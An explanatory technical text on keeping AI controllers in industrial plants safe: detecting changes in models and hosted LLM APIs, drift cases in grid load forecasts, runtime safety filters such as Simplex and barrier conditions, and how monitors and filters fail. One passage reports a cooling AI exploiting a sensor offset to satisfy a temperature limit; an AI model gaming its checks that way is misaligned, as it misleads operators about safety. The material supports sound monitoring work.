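A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, called a hash, which changes if any number in the model changes. The operator regularly computes the model's hash and compares it with an approved one, which has to be stored where someone who can alter the model can't alter it. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of the supplier's private key approved the file. Neither check measures the model's quality. A faulty update from the supplier still has a valid signature, and the hash of a model that keeps learning in operation changes after every update, whether or not the model has got worse.

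A version log records who changed what, when and why. An investigator can use it to explain a new hash, or to compare the date of a change with the date errors began to rise. But it includes only the changes that people or software enter in it.

In a replay, the operator feeds a fixed set of stored inputs through the model and compares the results with those of the approved version. The inputs should pass through the whole chain, including the software that prepares the data, because a change there can alter the output even if the model file stays the same. A replay can find only faults that affect the stored inputs. If ten days a year are holidays, a random sample of 50 past days has a 25% chance of containing none, and the replay would then miss a fault that affects only holidays.

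### Models that a supplier hosts

When a model runs on a supplier's computers, the operator cannot hash the model file. For a numerical forecaster, replaying stored inputs every night may be enough, since a deterministic model should return the same numbers apart from rounding. Large language models, which plants use mostly in their business networks, are less repeatable. Their internal probabilities for identical requests vary slightly with the server's hardware and the other requests it is processing at the same time.

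Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat this variation as noise. They repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They average these for each token over an earlier and a later batch of requests and compute

S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

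To judge whether S is large, they pool the requests, repeatedly shuffle them into two new batches, and calculate the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the original. If that share is below the chosen level, they conclude that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices they used.

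They then checked 189 hosted models hourly for over four months, using a much stricter alarm rule, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't answer. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or server software. It also needs output probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

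A later method needs only the model's reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to rank first. At the lowest temperature setting, the model should always return its top token, but these prompts return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. After a tiny change in the model, one of the two stops appearing. Three replies to one prompt are too few to show this, because an unchanged model has a 25% chance of returning the same token all three times. The researchers therefore used five prompts where possible and, in the field test, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

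Daily checks of 53 hosted models over 23 days detected eight such changes. One matched a public notice that Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. The same paper describes a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

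These methods detect a change from an earlier time, so they can't show whether the hosted model was the advertised one to begin with. Gao and colleagues checked this for Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, by comparing longer replies from each host with replies from the original weights. In summer 2024, MMD tests found differences at 11 of 31 hosted versions. They counted two replies as similar if they had the same token at many positions:

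k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

In simulations, this method detected most cases of compressed or watermarked models with an average of ten replies per prompt. It also detected that a model had been further trained on computer code by checking its replies to Wikipedia text, which suggests that replaying stored inputs can reveal an update even if they don't resemble the tasks the update was meant for. None of these studies measured whether the changed models did worse at a customer's task.

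### Documented cases: two load forecasts

Published accounts of drift in working industrial models are scarce. The two with the clearest numbers concern electricity demand forecasts, which grid operators use to decide how many power plants to have ready.

One forecasting error began with a software update at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. ERCOT forecasts demand mainly with its own models, which ERCOT (2024) describes as neural networks and linear regression. According to S&P Global (2023), an upgrade of the forecasting software went live on 6 December 2022. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) explains that the new version applied holidays differently, and the models then subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice.

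There was little to reveal the fault until Christmas, when a severe winter storm reached Texas. The forecast made on 20 December for demand on Christmas morning was 47,961 MW, 21% below the actual 60,870 MW. In the days before the storm, staff saw that the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low and switched to backup models from an outside supplier. The backup forecasts were also too low, though less so. The day-ahead forecast was 8% too low for the peak on 22 December and 4% too low for the record peak on 23 December.

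The software fault explains only part of this. *Review of Winter Storm Elliott* (Woodfin, 2023), a presentation to ERCOT's board, lists two other causes: the cold came faster and went deeper than the weather models had predicted, and the load models had almost no usable data from such temperatures. Other grid operators had similar errors without the faulty update. S&P Global reports errors of 9% at the Southwest Power Pool and 5.5% at the Midcontinent operator MISO, which found no December day in its records with comparable temperatures. In Texas, then, a model change coincided with covariate drift, and the published figures don't separate their effects. Itron, the software's supplier, denied fault and said ERCOT hadn't had time to test the enhancements thoroughly.

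The grid stayed stable. Woodfin credits operators who had deliberately prepared for more demand than the models forecast. Reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, against an emergency threshold of 2,300 MW.

An error detector would have helped little here, because the new software could appear to work normally on the ordinary days between 6 December and Christmas. A file hash would have shown only that ERCOT had installed an update, which it already knew. Testing the software on data from past Christmases would probably have exposed the fault before it mattered, and ERCOT has since decided to include holidays and other unusual cases in its upgrade tests.

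ERCOT also runs a useful check each month that it calls a backcast. As ERCOT describes it, staff run the current models again with the weather that actually occurred. This splits the forecast error in two:

forecast error = (backcast − actual demand) + (forecast − backcast)

The first bracket is the model's own error, and the second is the error from the weather forecast. Without separating the two, a run of poor weather forecasts would look like model drift. A soft sensor or a pump scheduler that depends on someone else's forecast could use the same method.

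The French case is a clear example of concept drift. Obst and colleagues studied generalised additive models, which add up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other factors. EDF, France's main electricity supplier, used this type of model as its lead forecasting tool. The average error of such models was usually around 1%, but it rose to around 5% in the first weeks of the spring 2020 lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

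When businesses closed in the lockdown, the daily pattern of demand on a Tuesday in March came to resemble a Saturday's, although the temperatures were ordinary. Tests on the calendar and the weather would not have detected this change. The models in the study also use demand from the day before and the week before, and a test on those inputs could have raised an alarm. A fivefold increase in error is hard to miss, however, and the cause was already known because the government had announced the lockdown. A slow, unannounced change of the same size would be a better test of drift detection.

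### Turbines and ship motors

Evidence from individual machines is less direct. Wind farm operators use models of normal power output to find turbines that underperform. In data from the turbine maker Vestas, *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) found a turbine that seemed to produce the same output at lower wind speeds than before. A recalibration appears to have caused the change. A model trained on the earlier data would have misjudged the turbine although nothing had broken.

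People still have to tell such causes apart. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) describes a platform that shows experts the difference between actual and predicted power, using readings taken every ten minutes. The experts mark periods of drift by hand and record their severity and probable cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor, maintenance or a deliberate limit on power. Any of these causes can produce the same departure from predicted power.

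*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) comes closer to a controlled test on real equipment. It uses a large amount of operating data from ship motors, but the overheating events and part of the drift are simulated. Adjusting the model for drift improved fault detection when the data's average shifted suddenly. In all three studies, the models monitor machines but do not control them.

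## Safe operating bounds that limit what the AI can do

ERCOT's staff noticed the low storm forecasts themselves and had days to switch to other models. An AI scheduler that sets a tank's inflow every ten seconds leaves people much less time to react. Engineers can put software between the AI and the equipment that limits what the AI can do even when no one has noticed a fault.

Software can enforce a safe operating bound or only raise an alarm when it is crossed. With a bound of 4.0 m, an alarm alerts an operator when the level passes it, but the scheduler stays in control until somebody acts. If the bound is enforced, the software checks every command and replaces any that would take the level past 4.0 m, whether the command results from drift, a faulty update or tampering. A badly chosen bound does more harm when enforced, because it overrides good commands rather than only wasting an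 operator's time. Even with enforcement, the system needs a separate safety trip that works if the enforcing software fails.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for enforcing bounds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts, which on the tank would work like this:

1. The AI scheduler proposes an inflow.
2. A monitor predicts the level that would result.
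3. A switching rule checks whether a backup controller could still keep the tank below 4.0 m from there. If so, the proposed inflow goes to the pumps.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over. On a tank, this can be a simple rule that stops the pumps at one level and starts them at another.
5. A return rule determines when the AI gets control back.

In this design, engineers have to verify the monitor, the rules and the backup controller, but not the AI. The backup can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The backup doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation, and proves that the system stays safe even if the backup sometimes proposes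 unsafe commands.

The backup has to take over before the level reaches the limit, because water keeps flowing for a while after the switch. Suppose the pumps are running at full power, the level is climbing 5 cm a minute, and the flow takes two minutes to stop. The level will rise 10 cm after the backup takes over. The monitor checks only every ten seconds, which can add 0.8 cm. The switch therefore has to happen by 3.89 m, or by 3.83 m with an allowance of three standard deviations for sensor noise. If the level reaches 3.95 m with the pumps at full power, no controller can keep it from passing the limit, even though the tank is still within it.

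*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A common switching rule shrinks the region of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step. The backup takes over as soon as the system leaves this smaller region.

The rule for returning control to the AI also needs a margin. If the backup took over at 3.83 m and gave control back at 3.82 m, a faulty scheduler would soon push the level up again, and control would keep passing back and forth. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. Their version can return control to the AI and retrain it after a failure. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum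 time, long enough for the system to settle.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a complete Simplex system for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Before deployment, they calculated the positions and headings from which each of two backup controllers can bring the robot back without breaking the limit. They did this separately for gentle and sharp bends. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicts where the AI's command would take the robot. It allows the command if at least one backup could recover from there on the current stretch of path. After a backup takes over, the AI regains control once the robot is inside a smaller region close to the path.

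The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. On an urban test track, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the backup took over three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also propose Simplex as the layer that keeps systems with larger AI models safe in operation. They present a research agenda and don't test the idea.

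### A barrier condition for the tank

A Simplex switch takes control away from the AI completely, while a control barrier condition limits each command more tightly as the system approaches the bound.

For the tank, let m be the margin below the limit:

m = 4.0 − level

The condition is that the margin may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

dm/dt ≥ −α · m

Here α is a constant that engineers choose. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so the level never passes 4.0 m. The volume balance turns this into a limit on the command. For a tank with floor area A, the margin changes at the rate dm/dt = −(inflow − outflow) / A. Putting this into the condition gives:

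inflow ≤ outflow + A · α · (4.0 − level)

If A is 10 square metres, α is 0.001 per second and the outflow to customers is 0.005 cubic metres per second (18 an hour), the AI may command an inflow of up to 0.015 cubic metres per second when the level is 3.0 m. The limit falls to 0.006 at 3.9 m and to 0.005, equal to the outflow, at 4.0 m. If the scheduler commands 0.012 at 3.9 m, the filter reduces the command to 0.006.

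The pumps can deliver 30 cubic metres an hour more than customers draw, so the condition has no effect until the level reaches 3.17 m. If the pumps stayed at full power from there, the level would reach the limit in 1/α seconds, which is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The flow takes two minutes to stop. A larger α restricts the AI less but gives the filter less time to act.

A single tank needs only this inequality and a similar one for the lower limit, but a valid barrier condition is much harder to find for a machine with many moving parts and limited motor power. Jäger and colleagues add that the filter may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long or have no solution. They also note that small fluctuations near the bound can repeatedly switch the constraint on and off, which wears out equipment.

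### Three filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre

Engineers often know a safe manoeuvre, such as braking or stopping the pumps, even if they can't write down a barrier condition. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that simulate such a manoeuvre to decide whether a command is safe.

The backup control barrier function (Backup CBF) simulates the backup from the current state and finds the smallest margin during that simulation. On the tank, this would be the distance between 4.0 m and the highest level reached after the pumps' stop command. The filter applies a barrier condition to that margin and picks the allowed command closest to the AI's.

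Model predictive shielding (MPS) checks the AI's command by simulating one time step under the AI, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the backup can hold the system indefinitely, MPS applies the AI's command. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The third filter, gatekeeper, runs the same test for many possible switching times and looks for the longest that passes:

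T* = longest time T for which "AI until T, then backup" is safe

The AI keeps control if T* is greater than zero. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper therefore accepts every command that MPS accepts. Gatekeeper also accepts some commands that MPS rejects, because a backup manoeuvre may be unsafe if it starts now but safe if it starts a few seconds later.

They tested the filters in three simulations. In the simplest, a robot had to avoid a round obstacle, and gatekeeper let the main controller run unchanged in a visibly larger set of positions than the other two filters did. In the second, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. Its backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. In the third, a car drove down a clear highway lane next to a moving obstacle, and its backup was to change to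 an empty lane. The table gives averages over five trials for each of the hallway and highway simulations.

| | Backup CBF | MPS | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: steps with the main controller's command unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: robot reached its goal | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: computing time per decision | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms (1.3 ms in parallel) |
| Highway: steps with the main controller's command unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
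| Highway: computing time per decision | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms (3.0 ms in parallel) |

With Backup CBF and MPS, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then continued. In the highway test, Backup CBF and MPS made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. The main controllers were conventional, so the tests show how much freedom each filter leaves a competent controller, not how well it contains a drifting AI. All three filters depend on an accurate model of the system. In these tests, gatekeeper's simulations ran the main controller for up to ten seconds before the backup took over, and if the physical system has drifted, errors can build up over that time.

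### Switching calibrated by conformal prediction

A neural network can learn the backup manoeuvre and estimate how safe it is, but the estimate may be wrong. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) corrects the estimate with the conformal method that other researchers use to set alarm thresholds.

Their network estimates a safety value V for each state. A positive value means that the learned backup should be able to avoid a collision from there. They took 10,000 calibration states, simulated the backup from each, and recorded by how much V had overestimated the true safety value. The correction q is a high quantile of these overestimates. At a setting that allows 6% of overestimates to exceed q, the backup takes over when

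V(next state) − q ≤ 0

The test used a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle while another came towards it. The main controller made no attempt to avoid either vehicle, and without a filter the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With five separately trained filters, each used alone, the rate was between 2% and 22%. An ensemble, which follows whichever of the five gives the highest corrected safety value, had a rate of 4%. That is one more failure in 50 trials than the best single filter, so the ensemble's main benefit is that one bad filter does little harm.

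The filter with the largest correction, 2.37, had the most failures, and the one with the smallest, 0.87, had the fewest. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because a large correction makes the backup take over far from danger, in states that were rare in its training. But the correction also measures how badly a network overestimates safety, so the filter with the most failures may have had the least accurate network. In either case, a larger safety margin didn't make up for a poor backup.

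The conformal guarantee holds only if the states in operation resemble the calibration states, but changing the switching rule changes which states occur. Tabbara and colleagues therefore also run the finished system from new starting points and count the failures. With two failures in 50 runs, their formula gives 95% confidence that at least 88% of similar runs are safe. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies car-following control, likewise finds that a changed filter needs new calibration or another bound on the shift. It also cautions that correct coverage of individual prediction errors doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays safe.

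### Google's cooling control and what followed

Few published accounts describe an AI operating within enforced bounds in a working plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is an early one, and describes an AI that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the action predicted to use the least energy among those that met its safety constraints.

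The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against constraints that the data centre's operators had written, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits. If the AI still violated a constraint, control moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

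Google chose to keep the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao gave no figures for how often the checks rejected an action or control fell back to the rules, so it's unclear how much the bounds restricted the AI in practice.

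A more detailed follow-up, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), reports using a similar algorithm to control the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

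The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as the lowest temperature it could request from a chiller, and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as the temperature of the supply water. The software could guarantee the action constraints by never proposing anything outside them. For the measurements it needed a prediction, so it kept only actions for which

predicted value + uncertainty ≤ limit

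with the uncertainty taken from the disagreement between ten neural networks. If an action broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or if no allowed action was left, the rule-based controller took over. Engineers could also switch the AI off by hand, and the building-control company Trane then had to switch it back on. The AI met the measurement constraints about as often as the rule-based controller, which also broke some of them because they were too tight.

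### Interventions and margins as signs of drift

An enforced bound also produces data that can reveal drift. The simplest measure is the intervention rate, which *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses to judge whether a controller still suits its filter:

intervention rate = steps with a command outside the bounds / all steps

A high intervention rate means that the AI often proposes actions the filter doesn't allow. The AI may have changed, the plant may now operate closer to its limits, or the filter may be out of date. Replaying stored plant states through the AI and the filter helps separate these causes. If the same states lead to more interventions than before, the AI or the filter has changed, and a file hash of each can show which. If they don't, the operator should look for a change in the plant or its inputs.

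The override rate means little without a baseline from the same filter. In the hallway simulation, gatekeeper overrode 12.5% of the main controller's commands and Backup CBF overrode 71.2%, although the controller was the same. The operator therefore needs a new baseline after any change to the filter.

Interventions also tend to come in runs, so counting separate episodes is safer than counting time steps. Suppose the tank's filter normally intervenes in an average of ten independent episodes a day. A day with 20 or more episodes then happens by chance about once in 290 days. If drift doubles the average to 20, slightly more than half of all days have at least 20 episodes, so an alarm set at 20 takes about two days on average to detect the drift.

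For some kinds of drift, the first intervention comes very late. When the scheduler overfills the tank by 1 cubic metre an hour, the barrier condition doesn't limit its commands until the level reaches 3.97 m. This takes 9.7 hours, only slightly less than the ten hours it takes to reach the fixed alarm at 4.0 m.

The margin between the AI's command and the highest allowed command shows this drift much earlier. It shrinks by 1 cubic metre an hour as soon as the overfilling starts, and then by another 3.6 for each hour that the level keeps rising. Noise in the level sensor gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.72, so the drift is clear after an hour if the margin is otherwise steady. Monitoring a tank that fills every night would require a model of the margin's normal daily pattern, as it would for the level.

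*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) tracked a different kind of margin, a measure of how stable a flying vehicle's control was. When an attack slowly biased the motion sensors, this measure crossed its threshold an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable. For small, irregular delays in the control loop, the lead was 5.1 seconds. A few seconds can be enough for a backup controller to respond, but not for a person. The test covered attacks on sensors and timing, and a drifting AI model might not affect stability at all.

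Interventions can also cause drift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that a filter changes the AI's actions, which determine the states that follow. The AI may then face situations that were rare in its training, which is covariate drift. If the AI handles them badly, the filter has to intervene more. The paper's remedy is to train the AI on more varied demonstrations so that it can continue from whatever state an intervention leaves it in.

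### Wrong commands inside the bounds

A bound keeps the system out of dangerous states, but the AI can still make bad decisions within it. The filter allows every command from the overfilling scheduler for 9.7 hours, although all of them are wrong. Other errors never push the system to a bound. Suppose the utility normally fills the tank at night, when electricity is cheap, and a faulty update makes the scheduler fill it in the afternoon instead. The level still moves between 2.4 and 3.6 m, so the filter never intervenes, but the electricity bill goes up.

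Tighter bounds catch more errors of this kind but also override more correct commands. A utility that allowed high inflow only at night would prevent the afternoon filling, but also the extra pumping that a hot afternoon might require. For errors that waste money or reduce quality but don't affect safety, tracking the model's errors usually works better, and an alarm is enough.

### Where the guarantees fail

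The proofs behind these filters assume a correct model of the plant. Jäger and colleagues measured what happens when the model is wrong. They injected a fault that reversed the main controller's steering and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step (50 milliseconds) ahead was enough, and the robot stayed within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. The real robot has wheel slip and other effects that the equations leave out. With a one-step prediction, it strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m from its path in the worst case of each test.

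Looking ten steps ahead prevented most violations, but three remained when the system could switch between the two backups. With 15 steps, the largest deviation was 0.68 m. Jäger and colleagues found the right number of steps by experiment, so the proof alone no longer guarantees safety. If the plant drifts after these tests, it could need a longer prediction.

Suppose the utility fits the tank with a new pump that delivers 10% more than the filter assumes. If the scheduler always commands the maximum, the level can settle 4.5 cm above the limit. That is harmless here because the tank overflows only at 4.5 m, but it would matter if damage began at the limit. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* describes a method that checks after every change that the filter's parameters still match the system's. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering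 for End-to-End Policies* (2026) similarly points out that a monitor can misrepresent how safe the system is when operating conditions differ from those the monitor was designed for.

A filter can still leave many runs unsafe even when it has an exact model. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that had an exact simulator of the robot tasks. The filter raised the share of safe runs in all eight combinations of robot controller and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4% of 500 runs. The filter made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe, and more than a third of the 500 runs were still unsafe.

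A learned prediction model can fail in less obvious ways. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often ignored the proposed action and predicted only from the state of the plant. Their average error was still low, because the old controller had nearly always acted the same way. But a filter that relies on such a network can't tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The team found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. An operator could repeat this test after every retraining.

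False sensor readings undermine a filter because it applies the limit to the reading, not to the water's actual temperature. In one of the cooling trials, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, and the AI learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F at the main sensor. If the chiller's sensor read too high, this was a clever saving. If the main sensor read too low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed, and no check based on that sensor could detect it. Recalibration is also risky, because once someone corrects the chiller's sensor, the same 47 °F setting produces water 2 °F above the limit until the AI adjusts.

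Sometimes no safe action exists. Suppose a water main bursts and the tank loses 0.020 cubic metres per second, while the pumps can deliver at most 0.0133. With the same α, the barrier condition for the lower limit of 2.0 m is:

inflow ≥ outflow − A · α · (level − 2.0)

Below 2.67 m, neither the pumps nor the backup controller can meet the constraint, so the filter needs a further rule, such as running the pumps at full power and calling an operator. In the cooling trials, some combinations of constraints were contradictory and left no action to choose from, so the rule-based controller took over until engineers had found the conflict.

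People can also weaken a bound to reduce interventions. Raising the tank's α from 0.001 to 0.01 per second would eliminate most of them, because the AI could command a flow of 0.015 cubic metres per second when the level is 3.9 m, instead of 0.006. But with the pumps at full power, the filter would not act until the level was 8 cm below the limit. The level would reach the limit in 100 seconds, and the flow takes two minutes to stop, so the filter could no longer keep the level below the limit.

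Relaxing a bound can be right when there is evidence that it is too strict. Luo and colleagues loosened several constraints after they saw the rule-based controller safely take actions that the AI was not allowed to take, and they worked through each change with Trane. But if interventions have recently become more frequent and nobody knows why, loosening the bound removes the sign of drift and some of the protection against it.

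## Updating the definition of normal as the plant changes

A behaviour-based monitor learns from old data, so it goes out of date when the plant changes. *DAICS* (2020), which presents a detector for industrial plants, reports that some devices in both the SWaT and WADI datasets behave differently in the test recordings than in the training recordings although nothing is wrong. The detector then raises false alarms. Updating the monitor stops these alarms, but it can also hide a real fault.

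### Four responses to a changed plant

When a monitor starts raising more alarms, the operator can leave it unchanged, move the threshold, refit the normal reference, or retrain the model that produces the expected readings.

Suppose a technician replaces the level sensor on the tank, and the new one reads 4 cm high. The water still stands at 3.0 m, but the readings now centre on 3.04 m. The monitor's thresholds are 6.6 cm either side of 3.0 m, a setting that gave nearly nine false alarms a day with the old sensor.

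If the operator changes nothing, about one reading in ten crosses the upper limit, and the monitor raises about 850 false alarms a day. These alarms would hide any real fault, though they might prompt someone to check the sensor.

Moving the threshold to 10.2 cm brings the false alarms back to nine a day, but the limits are now unevenly spaced around a typical reading. From that reading, the water has to rise only 6.2 cm to reach the upper limit but fall 14.2 cm to reach the lower one. A leak that lowers the level by 10 cm an hour would take 85 minutes to reach the lower limit instead of 40.

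Refitting the reference moves the centre to 3.04 m and keeps the old threshold, which restores the false alarm rate and the sensitivity. Retraining is necessary when the relations between variables have changed. For example, if a new dairy starts to draw water at night, a model that predicts inflow from the hour will be wrong by a different amount at each hour, and shifting a single mean can't correct that.

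All of these updates are appropriate only if the cause of the change is harmless. If the scheduler had begun to keep the tank 4 cm too full, the readings would have been the same, and refitting would have made its error part of the definition of normal.

### One detector on SWaT data from 2015 to 2019

SWaT's recordings from later years show how well a detector works after the plant and its sensors have drifted. Koistinen and colleagues at Aalto University trained their detector on data from 2015 and used conformal calibration to set a false positive rate of 0.001. They ran it on six days of normal data from 2017 and on two four-hour recordings from 2019, one with six attacks and the other with five.

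On the 2017 data, the false positive rate rose to about 0.01, or three to four alarms an hour instead of one every three hours. The same few sensors kept setting off the alarm, including a water-quality analyser, a type of sensor that Nijsse and colleagues left out of their own SWaT detector.

The detector reacts to jumps in its score, so a constant sensor offset might seem harmless. But the score averages squared errors, and for a normal error r and an offset b:

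(r + b)² = r² + 2br + b²

The last term is constant and cancels when the monitor compares two steps. The middle term fluctuates with the noise and grows with the offset. If the noise is normally distributed, an offset of three standard deviations makes that sensor's squared error fluctuate more than four times as much as before. This may partly explain the extra alarms.

Koistinen and colleagues tried two remedies, recalibrating the 2015 model's threshold on the 2017 data and training a new model on the same data. Both kept to their intended false positive rate in 2019, but neither detected that year's attacks effectively.

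They take the failure of recalibration as indirect evidence of concept drift, here a change in the plant's configuration. That change alone doesn't explain why the retrained model also failed, unless the plant changed again between 2017 and 2019. Six days of training data may have been too few, or the later attacks may have been harder to detect. Eleven attacks in eight hours of data are too few to tell which explanation is right.

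An operator of a running plant would have seen the alarm rate return to normal, but not the loss of detection, which was visible only because the 2019 recordings contain staged attacks. Operators can get some of the same information by adding artificial faults to recent readings, such as a shifted level or a frozen flow, and checking after every update that the monitor still reacts.

The size of the prediction errors is also worth tracking. In a version of the detector that monitors network messages and their contents, recalibration kept the false positive rate within bounds on the December 2019 data, but the prediction errors grew and the updated versions found only two of six attacks.

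The detection delays on the original 2015 attacks are also relevant to drift, because some of these attacks changed a reading gradually, as drift does, though much faster. In the examples that Koistinen and colleagues list, the first alarm came between 0 and 38 minutes after the attack began. The longest delay was for an attack that lowered a level reading by 0.5 mm a second. That attack lasted only 28 minutes, so the alarm came after it had ended, but it still counted as a detection because the evaluation accepts alarms close to an attack. The detector missed an attack that raised a reading by 1 mm a second for six minutes.

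The F1 score would have been a poor guide for choosing a threshold. The threshold with the highest F1 score, 0.77, found 15 of the attacks from 2015 with a false positive rate of 0.004. The conformal threshold found 20 with a false positive rate of 0.001, but its F1 score was 0.03 because it tends to raise an alarm when an attack starts and then stop, missing most of the attack's readings. A plain autoencoder scored 0.72 although it found only five attacks. Detection counts also need checking. For five of the 20 attacks, none of the three signals that contributed most to the alarm was one the intruder had targeted.

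### How a moving baseline absorbs drift

Some monitors avoid occasional recalibration by updating their baseline all the time. A common rule moves the baseline b a fraction λ of the way towards each new reading x:

new b = b + λ · (x − b)

Suppose the readings drift upward by d at every step, and leave noise aside for now. Let g be the gap between a new reading and the baseline. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap, and the drift then adds d:

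next g = (1 − λ) · g + d

The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, which happens at:

g = d / λ

With λ = 0.01 and d = 0.02 standard deviations per step, the gap settles at two standard deviations, so an alarm set to sound when the gap reaches three standard deviations never sounds, however far the readings drift. A fixed limit three standard deviations above the original mean trips after 3 / 0.02 = 150 steps, which is 25 minutes on the tank.

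With a gap of two standard deviations, noise would still push about one reading in six outside the three-sigma limits, and an operator would notice. If the drift is ten times slower, the gap is only 0.2 standard deviations, and the share of readings outside those limits rises from 0.27% to 0.32%, which nobody would notice. The fixed limit still trips after 1,500 steps, or just over four hours.

The formula also gives the memory a baseline needs, because the gap equals the drift over 1/λ readings. With λ = 0.01, the monitor reacts only to changes over roughly the last 17 minutes. If a sensor drifts by 1 cm a week, the baseline needs a two-week memory for the gap to reach even 2 cm, and it would then take weeks to accept a legitimate change.

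The same moving average can reveal drift if the monitor compares it with a fixed value, a method known as the exponentially weighted moving average chart. If the noise is independent from reading to reading, averaging reduces it to √(λ / (2 − λ)), or 0.07 standard deviations. A limit on the baseline itself, set half a standard deviation from the approved mean, would therefore almost never trip by chance. In the first example it trips after about 80 steps, sooner than the fixed limit on single readings. A plant can combine a baseline that follows the process, which keeps false alarms down, with a fixed limit on how far that baseline may move before a person has to approve the change.

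### Updating never, always or selectively

Shi and colleagues measured how updating the normal reference affects five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, a total of 15 detector-dataset pairs. GeCo predicts each signal with a short equation. The other four detectors use neural networks: GDN learns which sensors depend on each other, FuSAGNet combines reconstruction with forecasting, TranAD reconstructs readings with a transformer, and NSIBF adds Bayesian filtering to a neural model of the plant. Shi and colleagues left the trained models unchanged and refitted only the normal reference, which is the mean and covariance of the residuals.

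Each threshold was first set at the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should flag 1% of normal time. On the SWaT test recording, these thresholds flagged 78% to 80% of normal time for the four neural detectors and 1.3% for GeCo. Part of the difference may arise because GeCo's equations predict the next value largely from the current one, so a lasting shift in a sensor moves the prediction and the reading together.

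The table shows how two kinds of update affected the detector's results on SWaT. Each entry gives the share of attack time the detector flagged, then its false positive rate after the slash.

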